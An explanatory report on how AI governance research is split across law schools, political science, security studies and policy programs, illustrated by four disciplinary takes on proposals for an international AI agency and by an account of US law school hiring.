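# AI governance research across law schools, international relations and public policy programs

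## What AI governance research is and how universities divide it

AI governance means the rules, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and the term also refers to research on them. The rules include statutes, treaties, technical standards, company policies and the working habits of engineers. Much of the research concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. General-purpose systems can write, program and analyse on request, while other systems do a single job, such as reading X-rays. The systems that count as frontier AI change as stronger ones appear, so a law or treaty on frontier AI needs a test for deciding which systems it covers.

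Legal scholars, political scientists, security specialists and policy analysts all do AI governance research. They mostly work in different parts of the university, each with its own standards for hiring people, judging publications and granting permanent jobs. A researcher who wants a permanent job usually has to meet the standards of a law school, a political science department or a policy school.

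### What the field asks

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, outlined the field in an early research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018). He described it as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, meaning systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. It deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use these systems, and he distinguished it from AI safety, which deals with the technical side of building them.

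Dafoe sorted the questions into three clusters and compared them to the problems of building a new city. The planners need to know the price and strength of steel (the "technical landscape"). They need to understand what developers, residents and businesses each want, and how rivalry between them could hurt everyone ("AI politics"). They also need a plan for a city worth building ("ideal governance").

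One question about the technical landscape is how well outsiders can tell whether an AI system is safe. Two governments that agree to restrain dangerous development need a way to check on each other. If only people with access to the code can tell whether a system is safe, inspectors will need far more intrusive access, and governments will be slower to grant it. Dafoe listed AI, economic modelling, statistics, forecasting, the history of technology and neuroscience as expertise that would help with research on the technical landscape.

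In AI politics, Dafoe asked whether a race between developers becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. A developer far ahead can stop for safety tests, while one with a rival close behind may lose the lead by stopping. Dafoe thought the proposition plausible but wanted to know how robust it was, and he pointed to a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which a technology race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. Answering the question requires mathematical theory, historical cases and close contact with the people in the race. For research on AI politics, Dafoe called for specialists in domestic politics, international relations and national security.

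One problem in ideal governance is how to design an institution that is strong enough to control advanced AI but that neither a dictator nor an overbearing majority could capture. Countries have guarded against those dangers with varying mixtures of elections, independent courts, divided powers and federalism. Dafoe considered ideal governance the least developed part of the field. He urged its members to recruit political scientists and political economists, who already study such institutions, rather than reinvent good governance themselves. He also wanted scholars of ethics, psychology, public opinion, culture and religion to work on which values the institutions should serve.

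None of the clusters matches a university department. Checking compliance with an agreement on AI needs an engineer to establish what inspectors could see, a scholar of international relations to judge whether rivals would accept the inspections, and a lawyer to work out what powers the inspectors would have. Dafoe did not name law in his lists of expertise for the technical landscape or for AI politics, although he went on to discuss treaties, customary international law and standards. He wrote the agenda for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme risks, and someone who began from consumer protection or discrimination would have set a different one.

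### A broad field made of scattered work

Four years later, in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe argued for a broad field whose parts collaborate closely. He used the term descriptively for the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, and normatively for the aspiration that these lead to good decisions, which he described as effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive. A scholar doing descriptive work can explain why one country regulates AI and another does not without taking a view on what either should do.

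Dafoe argues for breadth partly because lessons from other subjects carry over to AI. He treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Such technologies tend to raise output, displace some workers and shift power between countries, so the history of earlier ones is evidence about AI. He also compares the problem of making a powerful AI system do what people intend to the long-standing problem of controlling corporations, armies and political parties. Societies' solutions to that older problem are a patchwork that sometimes fails badly, and political scientists know a good deal about those failures.

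Dafoe thinks the conflict some scholars see between studying AI's existing harms and studying existential risk is often misplaced, because the research and policy work each requires overlaps considerably. He recommends "scalable governance", meaning solutions to pressing problems that will still be useful against extreme ones. He cites technical safety research as a precedent, since it began largely with thought experiments about superintelligence and later added experimental programmes that start from existing systems.

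Dafoe gives examples of overlap but doesn't measure it, and two groups that want the same law can still compete for the same grants and posts. He also focuses on what the subject needs, which doesn't help a department head compare a candidate whose best article draws on contract law, deterrence theory and computer security with candidates who worked thoroughly in one of those fields.

In *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas found many reviews of the technical research on advanced AI but few attempts to map the research on governing it. He sorted the governance research into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies who could act and by what means, and work that proposes policies. A study could qualify without using the field's vocabulary or being about AI. For example, a history of how governments handled an earlier technology qualified if people working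 on AI could learn from it.

Maas drew on peer-reviewed articles, reports, books and posts on web forums. He roughly estimated that he had captured at best about 70% of the work on many of the questions, and probably less, since a significant portion of it was unpublished. Because some of the work appears in reports and forum posts, a hiring committee that reads only journals and academic books will miss some of what people in the field consider important. Maas also found more organised writing on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals.

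### How an academic career works

In the United States, an academic career usually runs from a degree through a temporary post to a probationary appointment, and then to a decision on permanent employment. At each stage, most of the people judging the researcher come from the researcher's home discipline. This would apply, for example, to someone who studies how governments could verify limits on the training of AI systems.

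A researcher who trains in political science spends about five to seven years on a doctorate, under a committee of mainly political scientists who must approve the thesis. One who trains in law takes a three-year professional degree and perhaps a doctorate as well. Either then takes a temporary post that gives them time to write. In most fields this is a postdoctoral fellowship, but future law professors often take a law teaching fellowship, which many schools call a visiting assistant professorship.

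She then applies for a tenure-track post, a probationary job that leads to a decision on permanent employment, or tenure. Political science departments generally advertise these posts by subfield, such as international relations or public law. "AI governance" may not appear in the advertisement, so she has to present herself as a scholar of international relations whose topic is AI. A committee of professors draws up a shortlist, the candidates present their research, the faculty votes, and the university's administration approves the choice.

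Probation commonly lasts about six years, though some law schools decide sooner. Towards the end, the department sends the candidate's publications to senior scholars at other universities for confidential assessment. Their letters typically address how original the work is, how much it has influenced the field and how the candidate compares with others at the same stage. The tenured professors read the letters and vote, and university committees and senior administrators review the result. A candidate who fails normally has to leave, often after one further year.

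The outside letters give the discipline influence even over a department that likes her work. Suppose she wrote her best paper with a computer scientist and published it at an engineering conference, and also wrote a report that a government agency used. A senior scholar of international relations may feel unable to judge the paper and may regard the report as public service, not research. This can happen without any hostility to AI governance, because the professors ask people whose judgement they trust, and those people know one field well. A joint appointment can bring in a wider set of readers, but it can also give her two departments' expectations to meet.

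The procedure explains why such a researcher's choice of home discipline affects what she writes, where she publishes it and with whom. It does not prove that she fares worse than her colleagues. A department may welcome an unusual subject when the methods are familiar, and a fashionable subject can attract students and money.

The main employers look for different things. Law schools want articles in law reviews, which are legal journals that students usually edit in the United States. Security studies, mostly a branch of international relations, covers war, deterrence, arms control and military technology. Its university centres often rely on grant-funded posts, which last only as long as the outside funding. Policy schools train people for government and employ faculty from several disciplines. Some of these faculty are professors of practice, appointed for their professional experience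 and usually without tenure. The table shows the common pattern in the United States, and every row has exceptions.

| Employer | Degree | Main publication | Method | Type of post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | Law degree, often a doctorate too | Law review article | Legal analysis | Tenure track |
| Political science department | Doctorate in political science | Peer-reviewed article or book | Statistics, models, case studies | Tenure track |
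| Security studies centre | Doctorate or government experience | Policy report or journal article | History, case studies | Often grant-funded |
| Policy school | Doctorate or senior government career | Article in a disciplinary journal | Statistics, policy evaluation | Tenure track or professor of practice |

A single piece of writing rarely satisfies two of these employers. A law review article is long, has hundreds of footnotes and normally ends with a proposal for changing the law. Editors of political science journals want a much shorter article that tests an answer to a question about how politics works.

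### Research assessment in the United Kingdom

In Britain, where universities have no American-style tenure vote, a national exercise called the Research Excellence Framework (REF) sorts research by discipline. It took place in 2014 and 2021, and the next round finishes in 2029, with submissions due by 24 November 2028. Under REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), finalised in November 2026, universities submit work to 34 "units of assessment", each with its own expert panel. The score is 55% research outputs (mostly publications), 25% case studies of research that had effects outside academia, and 20% research environment. The results guide the distribution of about £2 billion of research funding a year.

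REF 2029's *Units of assessment* has no unit for AI governance. It puts Law, Politics and International Studies, and Social Work and Social Policy in separate units within the social sciences. Computer Science and Informatics is grouped with the physical sciences and engineering, and Philosophy with the arts and humanities. A university with five people working on AI governance could have their work assessed in five different units.

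The rules allow for work that crosses these boundaries. Under the guidance on outputs first issued in June 2025, a university need not submit a paper to the unit that covers its author's contract, and it may enter the same paper in several units (REF 2029, 2025). Each panel scores the paper separately, so the scores may differ. The paper must fit the description of every unit that receives it, and entering it in more than two makes an audit more likely. If auditors find a mismatch, they remove the paper from that unit and the university receives an unclassified score in its place. A university can also ask a panel to consider seeking another panel's advice, and the contents list published with the final guidance adds a request for joint assessment. The organisers dropped the 2021 label for interdisciplinary work after feedback that it was ineffective.

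The main panels agreed to revise their unit descriptions to reflect changes in the disciplines, according to the *REF 2029 Criteria phase slide deck for panels* (2026), which was circulated by HoDoMS, the body for heads of British mathematics departments. The organisers were also preparing lists of roughly 30 to 50 subject terms per unit to help them recruit assessors and allocate outputs. If the Law list included a term for AI regulation, a paper on the subject would be more likely to reach an assessor who knows it.

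The panels' standards affect researchers well before the deadline. In October 2025, Oxford Faculty of Law's *Expanded REF2029 Outputs Criteria Guide* (2025) gave staff criteria for identifying and ranking their own publications, based partly on those the Law panel used in 2021. A legal scholar there who writes a paper with engineers therefore has to rank it by lawyers' criteria, three years before the university's submission.

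Politics departments have also been cautious about the form of the work they submit. In *Cultivating conformity or promoting pluralism?*, Farrand Carrapico and Wolff (2026) counted 4,146 outputs in the 2021 submissions to the politics panel, including 3,065 journal articles and 917 monographs. Only 20 were of a non-traditional kind, and six of those were research reports for outside bodies. The totals are uncertain, because a footnote in the same paper gives 3,572 journal articles and about 4,700 outputs, though the number of research reports is still six. The panel received the few non-traditional items well but wanted more explanation with some of them. Farrand Carrapico and Wolff attribute the scarcity partly to universities' fear of risk and partly to promotion criteria and grant rules built around books and articles. Universities have another reason to hold back policy reports, because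 they can use a report as evidence in a case study of outside impact, and a top-rated case study is worth more than a top-rated output.

Individual careers are under less pressure here than in an American tenure review, because the money goes to the university and a poor score for one paper does not end anyone's employment. The organisers of the 2029 round also want to move further away from assessing individuals. But the university must still assign each eligible research contract to a unit, so it has to classify a specialist in AI governance under law, politics or another listed subject.

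It is also unclear whether panels mark down work that crosses disciplines. Bournemouth University's *HEFCE RCUK report understanding the interdisciplinary research environment* (2016), a summary of studies for the research funders, reported that outputs declared as interdisciplinary did as well as others in the 2014 exercise, even though some researchers saw its structure as a barrier. But universities chose which outputs to submit, and presumably chose ones they expected to score well. The comparison therefore cannot show how many good papers they left out because no panel seemed suitable.

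## One question studied four ways: should there be an international agency for AI?

Some proposals for an international agency for AI are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors visit nuclear facilities to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Others are modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess published research and have no authority over governments. *International AI Institutions*, an Institute for Law & AI literature review by Maas and Villalobos, counts 49 proposals for new AI institutions.

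Scholars in law, international relations, security studies and policy analysis have each turned the question into one that their own methods can answer. Lawyers ask what powers an agency could have, and international relations scholars ask why governments would create one. Security specialists ask whether inspectors could check compliance without learning military secrets. Policy analysts compare the jobs an agency might do and the obstacles to each.

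### Law: where would the agency's powers come from?

An international agency has only the powers that governments give it, usually in a treaty, so a lawyer first looks at what existing law allows. Maas and Villalobos distinguish five approaches. Governments can regulate AI at home and count on the effects abroad, as with export controls on chips. They can apply existing international law, and many international lawyers think that human rights law and the laws of war already cover AI. They can give more work to existing organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. They can create a new institution copied from an earlier one, or they can create one without any close precedent. Only the last two approaches require governments to decide what a new agency should look like.

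Governments can also change the rules without creating a new body. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes how governments can reinterpret an old rule, add to an existing treaty or negotiate a new one. In 2015, for example, an amendment added provisions on autonomous vehicles to the 1968 Vienna Road Traffic Convention. Such an amendment is easier to negotiate than a new treaty, but it covers only the subject of the existing one.

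Maas and Villalobos sort possible new agencies by function. An agency could build scientific consensus, build political consensus, coordinate regulation, enforce standards, respond to emergencies, run joint research or distribute the benefits of AI. They draw on the record of existing organisations, including 35 that writers on AI often mention and 24 that those writers rarely mention, such as the committee that advises members of the Antarctic Treaty on environmental protection.

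They also collect the objections to each model. The IPCC, for instance, was founded after almost two decades of international scientific assessments, whereas scientists agree much less about some of AI's risks. Researchers who study digital technology also struggle to get data from companies, a problem climate scientists mostly do not have.

A founding treaty would also have to settle whether decisions require consensus or a majority vote, whether one body may have two mandates, as the IAEA does, and how to update the mandate as AI changes. Governments might also decide against a treaty. An informal club such as the G7 can often move faster, partly because its members already agree on much, but without a binding agreement its inspectors would have no legal right to enter a data centre.

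Legal work of this kind shows what governments once agreed to, which is weak evidence of what they would agree to now. Maas and Villalobos warn that people who model proposals on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much international politics has changed, and they note that the United States increasingly pursues nonbinding agreements instead of treaties.

### International relations: why would governments create it?

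Tallberg and colleagues want researchers to explain the international rules on AI as well as describe them. They cite the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, which counted 154 AI governance initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021. None of the international organisations had become the central regulator. Political scientists call this a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy. An AI agency would therefore be one of many bodies, and governments could take each issue to whichever suited them best.

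Governments can also compete for influence over existing organisations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, noted that elections for the leadership of the ITU had become more contentious, with governments that take very different approaches to the internet opposing each other.

Scholars of international relations have three broad explanations for why governments create international organisations. Some emphasise power, and would expect the United States, China and the European Union to support an agency only if its rules favoured them. Others emphasise shared interests, and argue that governments set up organisations because they lack information about each other, cannot make credible promises or want to reduce the cost of repeated negotiation. A third group studies how campaigners and professional networks change what governments consider acceptable. These explanations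 call for different evidence. A scholar of power might compare an agency's rules with what the strongest governments wanted, while a scholar of ideas might trace a phrase in its charter back to a campaign.

Tallberg and colleagues set out this programme but do not test it. They found in 2023 that most research on global AI governance was still descriptive or aimed at policy, and that few researchers had tried to explain the pattern. They also ask who should have a say in the rules and who should share in the benefits, questions that a study of why governments cooperate would not answer.

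In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international regimes to ask whether one body should oversee AI. A central body can prevent contradictory policies. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for other chemicals, although these are potent greenhouse gases, and correcting this took decades. The World Trade Organization, a centralised body, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. A single body would also spare poorer governments and civil society groups the expense of attending many meetings.

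But Cihon and colleagues argue that central bodies are slow to set up and adapt badly afterwards. For example, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut in 1947, while the 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. With a central body, companies need to lobby only one institution to influence the rules, and if that institution fails, everything it oversees suffers. Wide membership also conflicts with strict rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change gave up most of the binding obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

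Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, while a bad one could be worse than the present fragmentation, which they expected to last. Their examples are useful, but not all of them bear on centralisation. Both trade rounds took place under the same agreement, so the longer talks are better evidence about the effect of the number of parties than about the effect of centralisation. They also leave open what the body would do, which matters because an agency that publishes forecasts would raise few of the problems that one with inspectors would.

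### Security studies: could inspectors check compliance without exposing secrets?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals rarely avoid the cost of an arms race by agreeing to the outcome it would produce, though they often could. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain the lack of agreements, because a government could prove its compliance by letting the other side's inspectors look everywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse such inspections because the inspectors would learn too much.

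In their model, state B may arm in secret, and state A tries to detect it. A can respond with war, sanctions or more weapons of its own, all of which are costly. In each period B can try to arm at a cost k, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. A successful attempt becomes known at once, and A detects a failed one with probability τ.

A deal saves both sides the cost of conflict. Call that saving S. A can offer B up to the whole of S as a reward for not arming, and withdraws the offer if it catches B cheating. A deal can then hold only if

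δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

G is how much more B gets by becoming armed than it would get as punishment. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts future gains. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose the issues in dispute are worth 100 in total. War would leave A with 60 and B with 30, so a deal avoids a loss of 10. An armed B would get 70 from a war, a gain of 40. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 1, and δ is 0.99. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, A must be able to detect a failed attempt at least 22% of the time. If the chance of success is 20%, the minimum rises to 62%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

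Spies and satellites may be good enough to meet it, in which case the deal needs no inspectors. If they are not, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because enough inspection would deter B and both sides would avoid the losses from conflict.

In practice, inspections may also show A where B is weak, which makes attacking B more attractive. The deal therefore also has to meet a security requirement, which is that A must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep its word. In the example with a 10% chance of success, the value of war to A can rise from 60 to about 67. If it rises further, no division of the 100 would keep both sides in the deal. If even the least intrusive inspections that deter B would push the value of war past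 that limit, the two sides cannot reach an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence officers had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Full inspections could have shown that Iraq had no such weapons, but they would also have revealed to his enemies how to reach him.

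Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but could not agree on limits for land and air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. In the 1980s the United States first proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept the same terms. The two governments agreed in 1987 after the Americans proposed access to a single production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

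The cases fit the theory well, and the archival evidence about what officials feared is especially persuasive. Coe and Vaynman note that these arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, which makes the cases important but doesn't show how much of the spending the secrecy problem caused. They also say little about how governments come to negotiate. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that enforcement matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle. Vaynman has since worked on that question in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). According to New Books Network's summary of the book, uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible.

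Under this theory, AI is a hard case. Coe and Vaynman expect more intrusive inspections where a capability is small, quick to produce or hard to distinguish from civilian activity. They contrast nuclear reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and few, with turning nuclear material into a weapon, which people can do quickly and pass off as ordinary explosives testing. A large data centre resembles an enrichment plant in size, but the same building can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian benefits.

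Recent work on AI agreements tries to reduce what inspectors would have to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's concern about secrets to the AI industry, where the sensitive material includes trained models, algorithms and users' data. It notes that governments might hide or disperse data centres, and that inspectors who found one would still know little about its use. Examining the products that companies sell would miss violations in systems they keep to themselves. The proposed remedies, which the paper describes as at an early stage, include security features in chips, accounts of how much computing power each developer uses, and programmes for whistleblowers.

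*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors would have fewer unrelated secrets to discover. Engineers might also need to design new chips or fit existing ones with a secure processor and a tamper-proof case. AI systems might one day review confidential material and report only whether a developer had broken the rules, but they would first need to become more capable and safer. If governments needed verification soon, they would have to rely mostly on simpler methods.

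An international agency could help with the same problem. Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside monitor could receive full access and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to report violations and keep everything else secret, and they might not, because intelligence services infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

### Policy analysis: which jobs need doing, and who could do them?

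In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues listed jobs that someone might need to do internationally, such as setting safety standards or giving more countries access to AI, and the objectives each would serve. They noted which jobs existing bodies already did, then grouped the jobs into four possible institutions. The table gives the main precedents and obstacles for each institution.

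| Institution | Main job | A precedent | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI | IPCC | Too little research, political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization | Persuading governments to join, keeping the standards current |
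| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spread of dangerous technology, lack of infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct technical safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Access to companies' models, loss of safety staff at those companies |

Anyone using this method has to say what the agency is for. Someone who fears that poorer countries will miss the benefits of AI, for example, has no obvious reason to want inspectors. The method can also be used to find ways to persuade governments to join. Many countries refuse flights from places whose aviation authorities lack international certification, and Ho and colleagues suggest that governments could similarly restrict imports of AI from uncertified countries.

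Ho and colleagues thought a commission would be worthwhile in most circumstances but might fail to produce a consensus. Research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce, whereas the 234 scientists who wrote a recent IPCC assessment had 14,000 papers to draw on. Ho and colleagues thought a governance organisation might be valuable if the dangers were global and national technical defences could not deal with them. They doubted that the collaborative would be the best way to help poorer countries or that the safety project would be the best way to organise safety research.

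Ho and colleagues discuss feasibility, but they do not estimate what any of the four institutions would cost, which a finance ministry would want to know. They also do not rank the institutions, estimate how likely any of them is to succeed, or claim to have found the best grouping. Five of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. This gave the group direct knowledge of advanced AI, but it also connected the proposals to two companies that such institutions might regulate.

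### Where the answers conflict and where they fit together

The four approaches disagree about whether one agency should do several jobs. Ho and colleagues consider the commission and the safety project an obvious pair. They also suggest rewarding governments that accept restrictions with access to the collaborative's technology. Cihon and colleagues agree that a single body can save money, but warn that its failure would damage every task it had taken on.

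Coe and Vaynman's theory gives a stronger reason for separation. A government would admit an outside monitor only if it trusted the monitor to report nothing but its compliance. An agency that also built AI systems could use what its inspectors learned, and its engineers would come from countries with rival companies and armies. A security specialist would therefore keep monitoring and development apart, even though a policy analyst who wants to attract members has a reason to combine them. The IAEA's two mandates show that governments will sometimes accept a combination, but not that rivals would accept one that included building AI systems.

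The answers about inspecting data centres depend on each other. Ho and colleagues identify monitoring as a job that existing bodies were hardly doing, and Coe and Vaynman explain how much inspectors may see before a government refuses to admit them. A treaty would have to stay within that limit when setting out which buildings inspectors may enter, how much notice they must give and what they may report. Cihon and colleagues' work suggests that such strict clauses would probably attract few members at first. An agency designed from only one of these studies could have a sound mandate but no members, or a safe inspection method that no treaty authorises.

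### Do the researchers read each other?

The citations among these papers suggest that AI governance research is only partly divided. Maas and Villalobos discuss the commission that Ho and colleagues proposed, and Tallberg and colleagues cite Cihon and colleagues but not Coe and Vaynman. Ho and colleagues list 51 references, none of them to Tallberg, Cihon, or Coe and Vaynman and their co-authors. Timing explains some of the gaps, since Coe and Vaynman wrote before the others, and the articles by Ho and Tallberg and their colleagues both date from 2023.

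Researchers may also know an idea without citing a particular paper on it. Ho and colleagues clearly knew that secrecy makes verification difficult. They warn that inspections could reveal state secrets to adversaries, and they cite Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification*, which Coe and Vaynman also cite. Allison Carnegie, who co-wrote the policy paper with Ho, had earlier co-written research on nuclear intelligence that Coe and Vaynman discuss. But Ho and colleagues did not use Coe and Vaynman's argument about when the risk to secrets makes a deal impossible, which would have helped them judge whether their governance organisation could monitor anyone. By 2025, that argument had reached specialists in AI verification.

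At least three of the five main papers also had authors from more than one kind of institution. Tallberg's group had five political scientists and one member of a law faculty. Cihon, Maas and Kemp came from a centre for AI governance, a law faculty and a centre for the study of existential risk. Ho's group came from AI companies, a policy school and several universities. Coe and Vaynman, however, both worked in political science departments. These affiliations suggest some collaboration across disciplines, although they do not always show what someone trained in.

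Five papers, each chosen to represent a way of working, cannot show how divided the whole field is. A better test would take several hundred papers, classify their authors by training, and compare the number of citations between disciplines with the number expected by chance. The sample would need to include reports and forum posts as well as journal articles.

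## How law schools hire AI governance scholars

Scholars who want to build a career studying the legal powers of an international AI agency, or liability for harm caused by AI systems, will probably look for a post in a law school. American law schools have their own hiring route. Candidates earn a law degree, often followed by a clerkship or a doctorate, and then spend a year or more in a law teaching fellowship. They publish articles in law reviews and present one to the faculty of each school that is seriously considering them. Research on frontier AI can fit this route, but several steps are demanding for someone who first trained in political science or computer science.

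### From the law degree to the fellowship

The American law degree, the Juris Doctor (JD), follows a first degree in any subject. Where a candidate studied matters a great deal. Erwin (2022), in *So You Want to be an Environmental Law Professor*, found that 75% of new law professors in all subjects had attended a "T-14" school, one of the fourteen that have traditionally led the best-known ranking. Six schools (Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Chicago, New York University and Columbia) account for as much as half of new hires in many years, according to *Lawsky's Entry-Level Hiring Report for 25-26* on Leiter Reports, the blog of the Chicago law professor Brian Leiter.

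A degree from one of the six does not guarantee a job. Leiter puts New York University's success rate at one candidate in four or less in most years, while more than 80% of Chicago's candidates found jobs in 2025–26. But law schools admit students mainly on college grades and a test, which means much of the selection happens years before candidates have written about AI. A political scientist who becomes interested in AI law at 32, after finishing a doctorate, would have to study for three more years and pay tuition to get the degree.

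Many graduates then work as clerks for judges, usually for a year, researching cases and helping to draft opinions. Judges choose clerks largely based on grades and professors' recommendations. Clerks learn how courts reach decisions, which helps more with research on liability than on treaties or technical standards.

Law schools seem to accept a doctorate as an alternative to a Supreme Court clerkship as proof of ability. Among entry-level hires without a PhD at 26 top-ranked schools, 29% had clerked at the Supreme Court, according to a study summarised on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Only one person in the study had both a PhD and a Supreme Court clerkship. In 2014 and 2015, 22 of the 33 first-time hires at the top 26 schools had PhDs. This helps political scientists who also have law degrees.

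People who come to the subject through practical work are at more of a disadvantage. The study summarized by The Volokh Conspiracy found that new hires at the top schools averaged slightly over three years of legal practice in 2005–10, but only about one and a half by the last year it covered. Higher-ranked schools tended to hire professors with less experience. A lawyer who spends five years drafting AI rules for a regulator may learn more about the subject than she would from a doctorate, but she will have few articles.

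The law teaching fellowship gives candidates time to write those articles. Fellows usually teach a little, attend faculty workshops and get comments from professors who may later recommend them. The school can also see how they work before anyone considers them for a permanent job. But fellows spend one or two years on a temporary contract, often in a new city and for much less than a law firm would pay.

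Erwin found that 81% of the environmental law professors hired between 2011 and 2022 had held a fellowship, 79% had an additional degree and 44% had clerked. They started their first tenure-track jobs an average of about nine years after their law degrees, although the most common gap was five years. These figures cover only environmental law, but that field is a useful comparison for AI governance because it also draws on science and public policy.

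### Articles that law students choose

A hiring committee wants at least one substantial law review article, and student editors decide which articles most law reviews publish. Authors normally send the same article to several law reviews at once, according to Leiter Reports' *Advice for Academic Job Seekers*. An author with one offer can ask a more prestigious journal for a quick decision. Political science journals generally forbid simultaneous submission, and their expert reviewers can take months over each paper.

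The faster system suits AI governance, where an article about a new model or statute can go out of date within a year. But the editors have had only a year or two of legal training. They can check whether the footnotes support the text and whether the legal argument seems new. Without asking an expert, most cannot judge whether an author has correctly described how companies test a model for dangerous abilities. The editors may also know the author's name and employer, so a fellowship at a famous school can help an article before anyone reads it.

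Scholars trained outside law have to learn to write law review articles, which often exceed 20,000 words. A political scientist who has shown why governments resist inspections would have to add a legal problem and a solution, and a computer scientist would have to make a short conference paper several times longer. A law school may give the original papers less credit than the scholars' own disciplines would.

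Yonathan Arbel followed most of this route before he became known for work on AI. According to the University of Alabama School of Law's *Yonathan Arbel*, he took his first law degree in Jerusalem, clerked at the Supreme Court of Israel, earned a Harvard doctorate in law and held temporary posts at Harvard and Villanova. He writes on contracts, consumer protection and defamation as well as AI. He and David Hoffman wrote an article in the *New York University Law Review* on using AI to interpret contracts, which contract scholars could judge by the standards they already had.

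### The register, the job talk and the vote

Most entry-level hiring goes through a service of the Association of American Law Schools (AALS). Candidates pay $290 to enter their details in an online register, which opens in June. The AALS sends the first batch of entries to law schools in mid-August and a second in late September. In 2026 the schools planned to hold interviews online from 16 to 18 September, and several ran workshops in six regions beforehand to prepare candidates, as TaxProf Blog's *Pathways to Law Teaching Regional Workshops* (2026) reported.

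The first batch of candidates in 2026 had 380 people, slightly fewer than the year before, according to Leiter Reports' *First FAR distribution has 380 candidates* (2026). Sixteen of them listed jurisprudence, the philosophy of law, among their preferred subjects. Leiter, who works in that field, read their CVs and thought two were qualified to teach it and four more might be. Candidates who list AI law face the same kind of check if the hiring committee includes a specialist in it. Otherwise, the committee has to rely on other evidence, such as where they published and who recommends them.

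The hiring calendar is awkward for research on a fast-moving technology. To have an article accepted before the August deadline, a candidate often submits it in February or March. She interviews in the autumn and starts work the following summer, about 17 months after finishing the article. She therefore does better with an argument that will still hold after the next few AI models are released than with a detailed account of the current ones.

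Schools that like a candidate's interview invite her to visit, where the job talk matters most. She presents an article, usually for less than half an hour, and then takes questions from professors of tax, property, criminal law and other fields. The talk favours people who can explain an unfamiliar subject quickly and defend a legal argument to someone who has just heard it. An AI governance scholar may have to explain how developers train a model and still leave time for her main point. Someone without much legal training will also find it hard to predict the questions, since a professor of contracts may ask how her proposal would affect contracts.

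The faculty then votes, and the dean makes an offer. Leiter considers one month a reasonable time to decide and two weeks absurdly short. The new professor still has to get tenure, but law schools treat the first appointment as the bigger decision. *Entry-level legal academic hiring down 57.5%* (2014), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, called each entry-level hire a commitment of several million dollars because, in the blogger's view, nearly all law schools granted tenure as a formality. If so, a faculty with doubts about AI law as a subject has a strong reason to act on them before it hires anyone.

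### How many people get hired

Sarah Lawsky, a law professor at the University of Illinois, publishes the main count of entry-level hires in the United States. Her 31 May 2026 edition listed 105 tenure-track hires at 75 law schools for 2025–26, according to TaxProf Blog's *Prof. Lawsky’s Entry-Level Hiring Report (2025-2026)*. *Lawsky updates Entry-Level Law School Hiring Report*, from the University of Illinois College of Law, gives a later count of 108. The earlier figure of 105 is about 14% below the 2022–2025 average of 122 a year and 38% above the 2014–2021 average of 76.

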